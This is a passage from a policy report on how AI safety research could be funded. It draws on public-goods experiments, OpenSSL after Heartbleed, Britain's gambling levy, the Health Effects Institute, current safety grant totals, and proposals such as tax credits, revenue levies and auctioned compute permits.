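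AI safety seems to match the bottom row of the table, because nobody knows how much research and testing would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, or whether any fixed amount would be. In the experiment, uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation, so better estimates of how bad an AI disaster could be may help less than an agreed figure for what must be spent. A funder can set such a figure artificially by naming a project and its price and using the all-or-nothing pledges described earlier. This would make the project easier to fund, but it would not show whether the project was enough to prevent a catastrophe.

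### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

Software companies have faced a real version of this problem. OpenSSL is a free code library that encrypts internet connections so that nobody can read, for example, a password on its way to a bank. In April 2014 researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. The web-server programs that commonly relied on OpenSSL ran about two-thirds of active websites, and the monitoring company Netcraft estimated that around half a million secure sites were vulnerable.

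Steve Marquess, who managed OpenSSL's finances, wrote that month that the project typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. It also sold support contracts and consulting, but its total income had never reached $1 million in a year, and only one developer worked on the code full-time. In the week after the announcement, about 200 people donated roughly $9,000 in total. Marquess was grateful, but said the money would have to come from the companies and governments that used OpenSSL heavily.

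Within three weeks, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, announced a fund backed by some of these companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and IBM. Each promised at least $100,000 a year, roughly what Google earned in a minute, for three years. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and also supported other neglected projects.

Any of these companies would probably have gained more than $100,000 a year from a safer OpenSSL, even if it had paid alone, so ordinary free-riding cannot fully explain the earlier neglect. More likely, few executives knew how little money the project had. A Google engineer was one of the people who discovered the flaw, so the company was already contributing skilled work. After Heartbleed, Google also began maintaining a version of the library for its own needs. That version is public, but Google advises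 others not to depend on it, so part of the response went into something closer to a private good.

The funding lasted longer than the laboratory results might suggest. A successor organisation took over the fund's work in 2020, and in October 2021 its members committed $10 million a year. But the funding still left gaps. Two months later, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool maintained largely by volunteers. In 2024 an engineer found that somebody had planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that one unpaid person had mostly maintained. Companies will pay for a shared good once they have learned from a failure that they depend on it, but they are much worse at identifying the next such good before it fails. This is a serious weakness for AI safety if the first failure could be catastrophic.

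### From students to AI companies

The students in these experiments typically earned $20 to $35. It is uncertain how far their behaviour carries over to companies, whose managers answer to shareholders and have lawyers to read the agreement. Nobody has established what share of companies are conditional cooperators. The financial incentives are easier to compare.

Companies should find it easier to cooperate than the students in these experiments did, for several reasons. Frontier developers deal with one another year after year, with no announced final round in which they can safely free-ride. They can talk as much as competition law allows, and unlike the students, they can sign enforceable contracts. A large developer may also capture enough of the benefit from some research to pay for it alone, as a big user of OpenSSL could have done.

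Competition, by contrast, discourages voluntary giving. In the four-player game, a player who gives one token loses 0.6 while each of the others gains 0.4, so the giver falls a full token behind each of them. That gap doesn't matter to a student who only wants to earn more money, but it matters a great deal to a developer that is trying to stay ahead, especially if the contribution is a researcher or computing time that could have gone into its next model. If all four players have to give the same amount, nobody falls behind, so competition weakens voluntary giving much more than it weakens the case for an equal charge on everyone.

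Contributions to AI safety are also harder to observe than tokens in an experiment, because a developer can describe ordinary product testing as safety research, or publish a method after it has lost its commercial value. Conditional cooperators who cannot tell what others have given may assume that others gave little, and anyone trying to punish free-riders would often punish the wrong company. An agreement to pay cash into a pooled fund, which a separate body collects and spends, is easier to verify than a promise to do a certain amount of safety work in-house.

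Developers also differ in size, and in Zelmer's analysis players gave less when their resources were unequal. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment in which rich and poor players did much better once they could announce what they intended to give, because the rich could signal that they would make up for the poor. Charging each developer in proportion to its revenue would make that compensation mandatory, but the largest payers could then argue that they should control the fund.

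Finally, the students had to accept the experimenter's rules, whereas companies can lobby to change theirs. A developer might lobby for an exemption, or for a levy that falls mainly on its rivals. But developers willing to pay could also ask the government to require a holdout to pay. Kosfeld and colleagues' players could not do this, and most of their three-member organisations failed because they lacked a fourth member.

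## Research on gambling harm and air pollution, paid for by industry

For about two decades, Britain's gambling companies decided how much to give towards research on gambling harm and treatment for it. Since April 2025 they have had to pay a fixed levy. In the United States, vehicle makers have shared the cost of research on air pollution with their regulator since 1980. Both industries pay for studies that could lead to tighter rules on their products, so the money achieves little unless outsiders believe the results.

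### Britain's voluntary scheme

The charity that received most of the gambling money started in 2002, after a government review called for a body to fund research and treatment. It took the name GambleAware in 2016. According to its closing report (GambleAware, 2026), half its trustees still had links to the industry in 2012, and none did by 2018.

Under the voluntary scheme, the Gambling Commission, which licenses operators, required each of them to give something every year but let them choose the amount and the recipient. According to GambleAware's *2024/25 Supporters*, the charity asked for at least 0.1 per cent of gross gambling yield, which is what an operator keeps after paying out winnings, or £250 from the smallest firms. In 2023 the government complained in its announcement, *Major reform of gambling laws to protect vulnerable users in smartphone era*, that some companies had paid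 as little as £1.

Between April and June 2024, GambleAware received about £295,000 in gifts ranging from £7 to £40,000 (SBC News, *GambleAware unveils first RET contributions ahead of statutory levy change*, 2024). Most of the money normally came towards the end of the financial year, which made it hard to plan services. Income also varied widely from year to year. Focus Gaming News' *Gaming operators' donations to GambleAware increase by 255%* reports £16 million for nine months of 2021–22, which implies about £4.5 million for the same months a year earlier.

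That jump came after the five largest operators promised in 2020 to give £100 million over four years. Voluntary giving usually declines in laboratory experiments, but here it grew, and GambleAware received £49.5 million in 2023–24. The most likely explanation is the threat of a compulsory levy, which the Gambling Act 2005 already allowed ministers to impose. The government began a review of the Act in 2020.

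Four companies gave 94 per cent of the 2023–24 total, an average of nearly £12 million each. GambleAware says that it never acted on operators' requests about how to spend the money, and in 2024 the regulator, the Charity Commission, found no evidence that the industry had influenced its decisions. That finding is reassuring about how the charity was run, but it does not establish whether the research it paid for was biased. Testing for bias would require comparing those studies with similar ones that had other funders. Even without instructions from donors, a charity would know that offending one could cost it a quarter of its income.

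The doubts did damage even if they were mistaken. In its announcement, which the MP James Wild reproduced, the government acknowledges that the NHS and many researchers would not take the money because of its source. If the researchers most suspicious of the industry refuse its money, less suspicious ones will do more of the funded work. That research could favour the industry even if every author is honest.

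### The statutory levy

The Gambling Commission now sends each operator an invoice, and an operator that doesn't pay can lose its licence, according to Public Gaming. The government's guide, *Statutory gambling levy*, sets out the main rates:

| Type of operator | Levy, as a share of the previous year's gross gambling yield |
|---|---|
| Online gambling; gambling software | 1.1% |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% |
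| Racecourse bookmakers, bingo halls and adult arcades | 0.2% |
| Family arcades, pool betting and machine suppliers | 0.1% |

The National Lottery is exempt, and nobody has to pay a bill under £10. An online casino with a yield of £100 million pays £1.1 million, whereas £100,000 would have met GambleAware's request.

The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, more than twice what GambleAware had received in 2023–24. About 83 per cent came from online operators, according to a minister's answer to Parliament recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2025). The total is about 0.7 per cent of the industry's 2025–26 yield, as reported in Tupikova's *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* (2026). It is about a twelfth of the £1.4 billion that harmful gambling costs the economy each year, on the estimate used by UKRI, the national research funder. The levy therefore resembles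 the OECD's narrow version of the polluter-pays principle, because it pays for research, prevention and treatment but not for the rest of the damage.

The levy also does little to make gambling safer directly, because the rate depends on the type of gambling and not on how much harm each company does. An online casino that halved addiction among its customers would still pay 1.1 per cent, and its bill would fall only if its revenue did. Charging companies according to the harm they do would give them a better incentive, but somebody would have to measure that harm, and the levy is meant to fund some of the research that might make this possible.

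The government's policy is to divide the money three ways, and ministers have said they will keep the shares under review:

- Treatment gets 50 per cent, or about £60 million of the first year's receipts. NHS England and the Scottish and Welsh governments distribute it.
- Prevention gets 30 per cent, about £36 million. In England the distributor is the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID), part of the health department, and the Scottish and Welsh governments again handle their own shares.
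- Research gets 20 per cent, about £24 million. UKRI distributes most of it, and a small part goes to the Gambling Commission for research related to licensing.

By August 2026, UKRI had funded a national evidence centre, 19 research partnerships and more than 30 rapid reviews of existing evidence. The subjects include limits on gambling advertising, sponsorship in sport, and the link between gambling debts and suicide. A gambling company choosing its own research would be unlikely to start with these subjects. It is too soon to judge the quality of the results.

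### Complaints from companies and charities

The Betting and Gaming Council, the trade body for the larger operators, had said its members would welcome a compulsory levy if it was independent and went easier on land-based businesses, according to PoliticsHome's *BGC welcomes mandatory levy to fund research, education and treatment*. Small bookmakers were less happy with the result. The government had proposed to charge betting shops 0.4 per cent and to exempt the first £500,000 of yield. It then raised the rate to 0.5 per cent, among other changes meant to raise £90–100 million a year instead of £84 million, as reported in Racing Post's *Independent bookmakers face 'hammer blow' from new statutory levy on gambling operators*. A bookmaker with a yield of £400,000 now pays £2,000 and would have paid nothing under the original proposal. Since the levy brought in about £20 million more than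 the top of the government's range, the government could probably have exempted the smallest firms and still met its target.

Another complaint, made by the industry analyst Dan Waugh in Vixio's *UK Gambling Act Review*, is that the money will go to people with "a moral distaste for gambling". He has a point, because keeping operators away from the research doesn't make the researchers neutral. That is a reason to let sceptics check the data and methods, but it hardly justifies letting operators choose the researchers.

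Charities' more immediate problem was a gap in funding. Operators' duty to contribute under the old scheme ended on 31 March 2025, the first levy payments were not due until 1 October, and prevention grants would not be available until April 2026. GambleAware stopped accepting industry donations, continued on its reserves and money from regulatory settlements, and closed in March 2026. That month the government opened a short-term fund for charities, which Civil Society's *Short-term fund 'rapidly' set up after gambling levy raises £120m* (2026) describes as "rapidly established". Few small charities can put aside money to protect their services during such a change. GamCare, the largest frontline charity, had put aside £16 million, according to SBC News' *GamCare banks £16m buffer to protect frontline services under levy transition* (2026).

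The first list of prevention grants in England, announced in April 2026, totalled £25.4 million. An opinion article, LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026), accused OHID of turning down worthy applicants and said the old scheme's lack of transparency had continued. In November OHID added seven organisations, including the campaigning charity Gambling with Lives (Tupikova, 2026, *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*). The provisional total rose to £39.7 million for 40 organisations over two years (Evans, 2026, *OHID expands gambling-harm funding to £39.7 million across 40 organisations*). Charities that used to depend on a few large companies for money now depend on officials, including some at NHS England, which the government is abolishing.

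### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) is an American non-profit that funds research on how air pollution affects health. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the vehicle industry set it up together, and the institute's *HEI Sponsors* describes their contributions as typically balanced. The 2025 sponsor list has 19 vehicle and engine makers, including Ford, Toyota and Volkswagen.

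A record in HigherGov, a database of government awards, of EPA's latest grant describes how the institute handles a study. Sponsors help identify the questions for a five-year plan. A research committee then invites proposals on those questions, has outside scientists assess them, chooses the winners and oversees their work. An independent board approves the funding after examining how the committee chose. When a study is finished, a separate review committee writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses, which HEI publishes alongside the report.

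A vehicle maker can therefore influence what HEI studies, but not who does the research or what they conclude. Because HEI publishes a report on every study it funds, a sponsor can't suppress an unwelcome one. The second committee deals with a bias unrelated to sponsors. People who have chosen a project and supervised it for years want it to have been worthwhile, so somebody else should judge it.

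Having two sponsors with different interests also helps. EPA would like evidence that supports its rules, while vehicle makers would like to avoid expensive rules that do little good. Either sponsor would have a reason to expose a study slanted in the other's favor.

### The Six Cities reanalysis

The best-known test of these arrangements concerned research that HEI had not funded. In 1993, Harvard researchers published a study that had followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, they found that the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. This study and a larger one using American Cancer Society data became the scientific basis for EPA's 1997 limits on fine particles. Industry groups and some members of Congress questioned the studies' reliability. Outsiders could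 not easily check the results because the data included confidential information about the participants.

HEI commissioned a new team to reanalyse both studies. The Harvard researchers gave the team their data, and HEI published the results in 2000. The team put the difference in death rates in the Six Cities comparison at 28 per cent, almost the same as the original figure. It also found complications, such as a stronger association among people with less education. HEI's *Annual Report 2025* calls the reanalysis a model for independent evaluation of research that matters to policy.

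The Health Effects Institute (HEI), which is partly funded by vehicle makers, confirmed a finding that justified stricter pollution limits. This is good evidence that industry money did not determine the answer, but it would be stronger if both of HEI's main sponsors had disliked the result. The finding suited the EPA, the other main sponsor, and much of the cost of the limits fell on power plants and other industries that did not fund HEI.

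### How secure HEI's money is

In 2011, EPA awarded HEI $25 million for five years (EPOnline, *EPA Awards $25M to Support HEI Research on Air Quality*, 2011). It awarded the same amount for April 2020 to March 2025 (EPA, *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)*). The current five-year grant, which began in September 2025, is for $15 million, a 40 per cent cut before inflation.

HEI's finances were already weakening in the year to June 2025. EPA's grants for its main air-pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.25 million. EPA's share of those two sources therefore fell from 45 per cent to 30 per cent, which weakens the protection that comes from balanced funding. EPA's spending on separate contracts with HEI for energy research rose from $2.4 million to $5.1 million, so its total payments rose slightly. But HEI still spent $2.5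 million more than it received, and another two years like that would use up most of the $5.9 million in net assets it had at the end of the year.

The vehicle makers' contributions have been steadier than the rest of the funding, although no levy requires them. The makers expect EPA to regulate emissions whatever the results, so they presumably want research that will withstand scrutiny when they dispute a rule.

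### Compulsion and separation

Compulsory payment stopped British operators from meeting their obligation with £7 gifts, and it made the total larger and easier to predict, but it did not by itself make the research independent. Under the old scheme, a licence condition already required operators to contribute, but they still decided whom to pay. The research became more independent because the money went to public bodies that no single operator can reward or punish.

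GambleAware had a separate board too, yet many researchers would not take its money. HEI's separation from industry is more convincing because the regulator pays part of its costs and because outsiders can read a critical review of each study. An AI research fund could copy both features, whether its income came from a levy or donations. Its sponsors could propose questions, such as how to detect deception in a model, while separate committees chose the researchers and reviewed the results.

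Researchers also need data, which neither a levy nor a set of committees provides. Gambling operators hold the records of their customers' bets, and the Six Cities reanalysis required Harvard's cooperation. Researchers studying AI have a similar problem when a developer will not let them examine its model or training records. A funding agreement could require the developer to provide access as well as money, with safeguards for trade secrets and private data.

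Both arrangements also leave the government with a lot of power. British ministers set the levy's rates and shares, and EPA can shrink its grant to HEI. Governments can also ignore the findings. In January 2026, EPA decided to stop calculating the monetary value of health benefits when it sets air-pollution limits (Feldscher, 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*), so although HEI can still show that cleaner air prevents deaths, EPA will no longer put a dollar value on preventing them.

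## Who pays for AI safety research

AI developers, companies that give to outside researchers, philanthropists and governments all pay for AI safety research. Nobody has settled how they should divide the cost. Each group publishes a different kind of figure, so the figures cannot simply be added together.

### Grants, budgets and computing power

The fullest list of grants is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund runs a platform for public grants and appears in its own list. Its figures give these totals:

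| Payer | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | 2025: published grants from two funds. 2026: all catastrophic risks, not only AI |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | An estimate for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity and AI's effect on young people |
| Other listed funders | $157m | $602m | Mostly targets for 2026. Some money passes through two funders |
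| Total | $566m | $1.85bn | Somewhat too high, because of the double counting |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied about 72 per cent of the 2025 total. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who made their fortune from Facebook. Coefficient's own figure for 2025 is $351 million. This covers technical safety research, security, and "fieldbuilding" (training people and starting organisations), so even the narrower count includes much besides research. Spending has still grown sharply. Toby Ord estimated that the world spent $10–50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*.

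Much of this philanthropy depends on how well the AI industry does. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, writes that a further $40 billion a year depends on two stock-market listings, though that figure presumably covers many causes. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another large donor, also have much of their wealth tied up in AI. A crash in AI valuations could therefore cut grants just when developers were also trying to save money. One person Chen consulted thought this might not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled.

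Companies' gifts to outside researchers have been smaller. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, set up its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. The fund gave out most of that in 2024 and 2025, had announced no grants in 2026 as of November, and appears to be winding down. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may give about 25 times as much in one year. But it has not published a list of its AI resilience grants, and safety researchers cannot apply for one. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia promised computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

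Among governments, Britain seems to spend the most. Its AI Security Institute has reported a budget of £66 million a year, which covers model testing as well as research. The institute's Alignment Project, a pooled fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended, has more than £27 million. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several charities, but nobody has published how much each gave. In 2024 Congress provided $10 million for the American institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center works with two federal research agencies on AI Forge, which offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work. In 2025 the European Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models, work that is closer to assurance than to research.

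*A Genealogy of AI Safety* concludes that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. That is hard to reconcile with the budgets of the British and American institutes, which together total about $100 million a year, less than a fifth of the 2025 grants in the table. The conclusion might hold if multi-year programmes are counted in full when governments announce them.

Developers' in-house spending is probably the largest source of funding, but the evidence for this is thin. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its AI research and development computing power between 13 and 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The company cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share does not measure the whole effort (凤凰网, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*,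 2026). The figure also covers only one company and one week. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators working inside the company monitor such numbers (Anthropic, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*).

Counting published papers is a poor way to measure how much of AI companies' research is on safety. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* points out that companies publish little of their work on making language models more capable, so the count overstates safety's share.

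At Anthropic's rate, a developer that spent $10 billion a year on research computing would spend $600 million of it on safety, more than all the grants in the table for 2025. It would still spend nearly $16 on other research computing for every $1 on safety. A $10 billion budget is plausible, since *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Funders expect to make grants in 2026 worth about 0.2 per cent of that, although the commitments presumably run for several years and much of the computing power will serve customers.

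### Whether AI companies free-ride

Some safety research helps a company sell its product. A bank won't buy a chatbot that insults its customers, so a developer has good reason to pay for training that prevents this. Investors also expect some safety work to make money, and *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts about $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups. Other research, such as a published method for detecting deception, mostly helps the developer's rivals and the public.

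We should expect free-riding mainly on the second kind of research, and the Frontier Model Forum's fund is consistent with this. Some of the richest companies in the world contributed a little over $10 million, and three years later they do not seem to have renewed the fund. Philanthropists gave more than 50 times that amount in 2025 alone.

But developers publish some research that their rivals can use. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, gets about 37 times the scientific attention expected from its roughly $1 million in grants. This is probably because developers pay for much of the work themselves and publish it. They have reason to publish even though rivals benefit, because publishing attracts good researchers and improves a company's reputation.

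A company can also spend too little for reasons other than free-riding. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of its computing power to a new team working on severe risks from advanced AI. Less than a year later the team no longer existed. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel quotes Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, who wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI could have used the team's results whether or not its rivals contributed. The more immediate problem was probably that its product teams wanted the same chips.

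Nvidia has less reason to free-ride than a developer does. It sells chips to many competing developers, so it gains from a safer industry whichever of them wins. If Nvidia valued the computing power in its $250 million gift at the market price, the gift should also cost it less than that.

### Who invests when customers notice the errors

Tsoy's model describes the commercial kind of safety work in more detail. The AI provider first chooses how much safety training to do. The firms that build on its system then negotiate their access fees, add safety training of their own, and finally decide how much to sell. Accidents such as bad legal advice from a travel agency's chatbot cost the firms money, so a firm's cost per unit of output is:

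c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the provider uses and k is the amount the firm adds. The parameter a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b affects the extra cost from having little safety data, and β describes how quickly more data helps. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data are less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own.

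A firm that has fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its competitors. Taking business from competitors doesn't increase the industry's total profit, so competing firms spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. Suppose there are five firms with moderately similar products (0.5 on the model's scale), and doubling the safety data halves the extra cost. The model's formulas then imply that firms aim for about 53 per cent more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit. If we also count what customers gain from cheaper products, the firms' target is about 3 per cent too low. Neither comparison directly includes the harm that accidents do to customers.

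The provider may invest too little because each firm negotiates its fee separately, even though all of them would gain from paying jointly for more. In this model, the effect of a subsidy depends on who gets it. Suppose each firm wants the equivalent of 100 units of safety data and the provider supplies 40, so the firm adds 60. If a subsidy persuades the provider to supply 50, the firm adds only 50 and the total is still 100. A subsidy that makes the firm's own data cheaper might raise its target, and so the total, to 110. Subsidising the provider makes the product safer only if the provider already supplies everything the firms want, so that they add nothing. Otherwise the provider's extra data replaces the firms' own one for one, which is the earlier worry about public grants replacing private spending. Keiser and Shapiro, by contrast, found little replacement when American cities received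 sewage grants.

The government could instead set a minimum level of safety. In the model, this never reduces investment, and taxpayers pay only for enforcement. But a very strict rule could deter firms from using AI or drive the provider out of the market. These results apply only to everyday errors, not catastrophes.

### Benchmarks as public goods

Benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI models, are a good example of research that companies have too little reason to fund. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat a benchmark score as an imperfect signal:

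score = true quality + bias + noise / B

B is the benchmark's validity, or how well its questions distinguish between models. If validity falls by half, the noise doubles. Validity falls as models improve, because a question that every model answers correctly doesn't help identify the best one. It also falls when the questions leak into training data. The questions that still distinguish between models are the hardest ones, and only a few experts can write them.

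Those experts are expensive. Esposito and Zhang studied more than 1,000 professionals at micro1, a company that recruits people for AI training and evaluation. These professionals typically earned more per hour there than in their main jobs, and this premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. The data come from a company that sells such labour, and they show only that difficult work is well paid. They don't measure how much the public gains from a better benchmark.

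The argument for underinvestment depends only on the claim that whoever pays for a benchmark captures just part of its value, not on that figure. Suppose a new set of hard questions would cost $1 million and be worth $3 million to developers, regulators and customers together. A company that captured a fifth of that value would get $600,000, so it would not pay for the questions. A developer might still pay if it could choose questions that suited its own model, but that would make the benchmark a less fair test. Esposito and Zhang expect both too few independent benchmarks and too many that favor the developer paying for them.

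They propose public or "quasi-public" funding with independent governance. They would publish the methods but keep the questions in current use secret, because publication spoils them. This complicates the claim that a benchmark is a public good, since everyone can share the trustworthy results but the owner can withhold the questions. The owner could therefore charge developers to take the test, although that raises the problem of who pays the evaluator.

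### A third of the research budget

The boldest proposal, and one of the oldest, came in October 2023. According to Insurance Journal, a group of leading researchers, including three Turing Award winners, called on companies and governments to devote at least a third of their AI research and development funding to safety and ethical use. To devote a third of its research computing to safety, Anthropic would have to raise safety's share more than fivefold, from 6 per cent.

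Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers during a period of very rapid progress. Extra computing power for safety research has to come from one of the other two uses. Taking it from customers makes today's service worse, while taking it from capability research delays the better services that customers would get at the end of the period. If those later services are valuable enough, taking computing power from customers sacrifices less value. Otherwise, taking it from capability research does.

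In Gan's baseline simulation, safety work that customers pay for, done mostly early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial risk is lower. These percentages depend on how much safety research reduces the danger, which nobody knows. The comparison between the two sources is more useful because it does not change with the initial level of risk.

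A company could also raise safety's share of its research to a third without doing five times as much safety research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want developers to slow down by moving computing power away from capability research. In their illustration, which uses invented figures, capability research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of a company's computing power and other research rises from 4 to 11 per cent. Other research then makes up 37 per cent of all research, up from 6 per cent, although the amount has less than tripled. Most of the computing power taken from capability research goes to customers. That might be a good policy for someone who wants slower progress, but a funder who wants more safety research should set a target for the amount as well as the share.

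Any such target also gives companies a reason to relabel ordinary work as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a company short of its target will call that training safety research. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) argues that a definition must hold up even when companies reframe what they do, and that it is better to count some harmless work as capability research than to miss real capability research. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check companies' reports of how they use their computing power. This should catch false reporting, but auditors would still have to decide how to classify work that serves both safety and capabilities.

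### Tax credits

A tax credit makes taxpayers share the cost of research that a company chooses. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes one worth 25 per cent of a developer's spending on security and responsible development. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than it did the previous year, publish its findings and maintain a public safety framework. The group's *AI Security Tax Incentive* recommends that the credit expire after ten years, so that Congress has to review it.

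The cost of the proposal depends heavily on how the credit works. Haykel, who explains the proposal for the group, calculates that a developer with $40 million of qualifying research would receive a credit of $10 million, but then describes the $10 million as income exempt from tax. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, that exemption would save the company only $2.1 million, whereas an ordinary credit would save it the full $10 million.

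The condition about the previous year leaves a similar gap. If the company spent $39 million last year and spends $40 million now, a credit on the whole amount would cost taxpayers $10 million for $1 million of additional research. A credit on the increase alone would cost $250,000, but it would reward a company that starts from a low level more than one that has spent heavily for years.

Companies could easily claim the credit for ordinary work. Its eight categories include data privacy, fairness and "human-AI collaboration", which could cover a lot of product design. The duty to publish helps because outsiders can judge whether the work was useful and rivals can use it. But companies would still choose what to study, so a developer could claim the credit for making its chatbot more polite and leave research on deception to others.

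Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel of the University of Alabama propose a broader scheme, summarised in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*. They would combine research credits with credits for customers who buy safe AI products and rising tax penalties for companies that do not comply. The penalties would fund public safety research, so companies that did not comply would pay part of the bill. This funding would be unreliable, though, because penalties that worked well would soon raise very little. The customer credit also requires an official definition of a safe product, and sellers would lobby hard over it.

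### A levy or auctioned permits

A levy on revenue avoids much of the relabelling problem because the amount a company owes does not depend on how it describes its research. Suppose frontier developers together have $100 billion in annual revenue. A levy of 0.5 per cent would raise $500 million, nearly as much as all the grants in the table for 2025. A developer with $40 billion of that revenue would pay $200 million. Customers would bear about three-quarters of the levy, according to the earlier estimate from Tsoy's model.

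The government could charge companies based on their spending on computing power instead of their revenue. At the same rate, Anthropic's computing commitments of roughly $800 billion would yield about $4 billion over the life of the contracts. This charge would fall more heavily on companies that train large models, including those with few customers so far.

Developers would probably ask to deduct their own safety research from the levy, as companies already doing a lot of it would otherwise pay twice. The request is reasonable, but granting it would bring back the incentive to relabel other work as safety research. A better compromise might be to allow deductions only for research that a company publishes and that an independent committee accepts as useful to others. University researchers and others who receive levy money could also relabel their work to suit the funder, but they would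 have to persuade someone other than their employer.

Auctioned permits are another way to charge for computing power. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes capping the computing power available for high-stakes training and issuing tradable permits to use it. Independent evaluations would determine how many permits each company needed. Suppose two developers each plan a training run of 100 units, and permits cost $1 million each. If the developer with strong safeguards needs 80 permits and the other needs 150, the first pays $70 million less, whereas a flat levy on computing power would charge both the same.

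Christoph would use auction revenue for audits, testing facilities and other safety-related public goods in countries that lack them. The income would vary with the permit price, so it would suit equipment and one-off projects better than researchers' salaries. Christoph also warns that companies could split a training run into smaller pieces to avoid the rules, and that computing power is not itself a harm. An efficient company may train a dangerous model with relatively little computing power.

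These proposals differ most in who chooses the research:

| Proposal | Who pays first | How easily ordinary work passes as safety | Who sets the research agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of research budgets | Developers, and governments for their own programmes | Very easily | Each developer or government |
| 25 per cent tax credit | Developers, with taxpayers refunding part | Easily, though publication helps | Developers, within broad categories |
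| Research and customer credits plus penalties | Taxpayers and companies that break the rules | Easily for the credits | Developers for credits; public bodies for penalty money |
| Levy without deductions | All covered developers | Not at all when paying; somewhat when applying for grants | Whoever runs the fund |
| Auctioned permits | Developers that train large models | Companies would more likely split training runs or court a low risk rating | Whoever spends the auction revenue |

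The levy looks like the best of these options for research that also benefits a developer's rivals. It removes the advantage of not contributing and lets someone other than the developer choose the research questions. Tax credits make more sense when only the developer has the models and staff to do the work.

### The AI tax bills of 2026

American politicians have proposed taxing AI, but for purposes other than safety research. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill from August that would charge large AI companies 2 per cent of the value of the tokens their models process or 3 per cent of their AI revenue, whichever is higher. The rates would rise with unemployment, and the proceeds would fund jobs in areas such as housing construction and child care.

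The Senate proposals have similar aims. Ron Wyden would tax AI through data centres and a new excise, and spend some of the revenue on displaced workers. Elizabeth Warren would base a tax partly on data centres' energy use and invest the proceeds in workers. Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to give Americans a stake in them. Osmonbekov mentions no share for safety research in any of these plans, so the best estimate is that they would provide nothing for it.

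The House bill's 3 per cent would raise $3 billion on $100 billion of revenue. Reserving a tenth of that for safety research would provide $300 million a year, about three times the combined budgets of the British and American institutes.

Anthropic has shown the same preference in its own giving. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs* that the company announced $200 million in June 2026 for research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy. That is nearly 20 times what the Frontier Model Forum's members and their partners put into the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested a 3 per cent tax on revenue from model use, which the government would redistribute. Helping displaced workers is politically attractive because people who lose a job to AI know it and can vote accordingly, whereas nobody can identify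 the people a safety project has saved.

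## Who hires the checker: bond ratings and factory audits

An outside check on a company is useful only if the company cannot buy the answer it wants. Assurance is therefore harder to fund than research, because somebody has to hire the checker as well as fund the work. The organisation being checked usually does both, which is called "auditee pays", or "issuer pays" for bonds. Bond ratings and factory audits provide unusually direct evidence of what happens under this arrangement and what changes when somebody else hires the checker.

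### Why rating agencies stopped charging investors

A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and a rating grades how likely the borrower is to repay it. In 1909 John Moody published a book that gave letter grades to most listed American railroad bonds. For about sixty years, his company and its competitors earned their money by selling ratings to investors, a simple form of the beneficiary-pays model.

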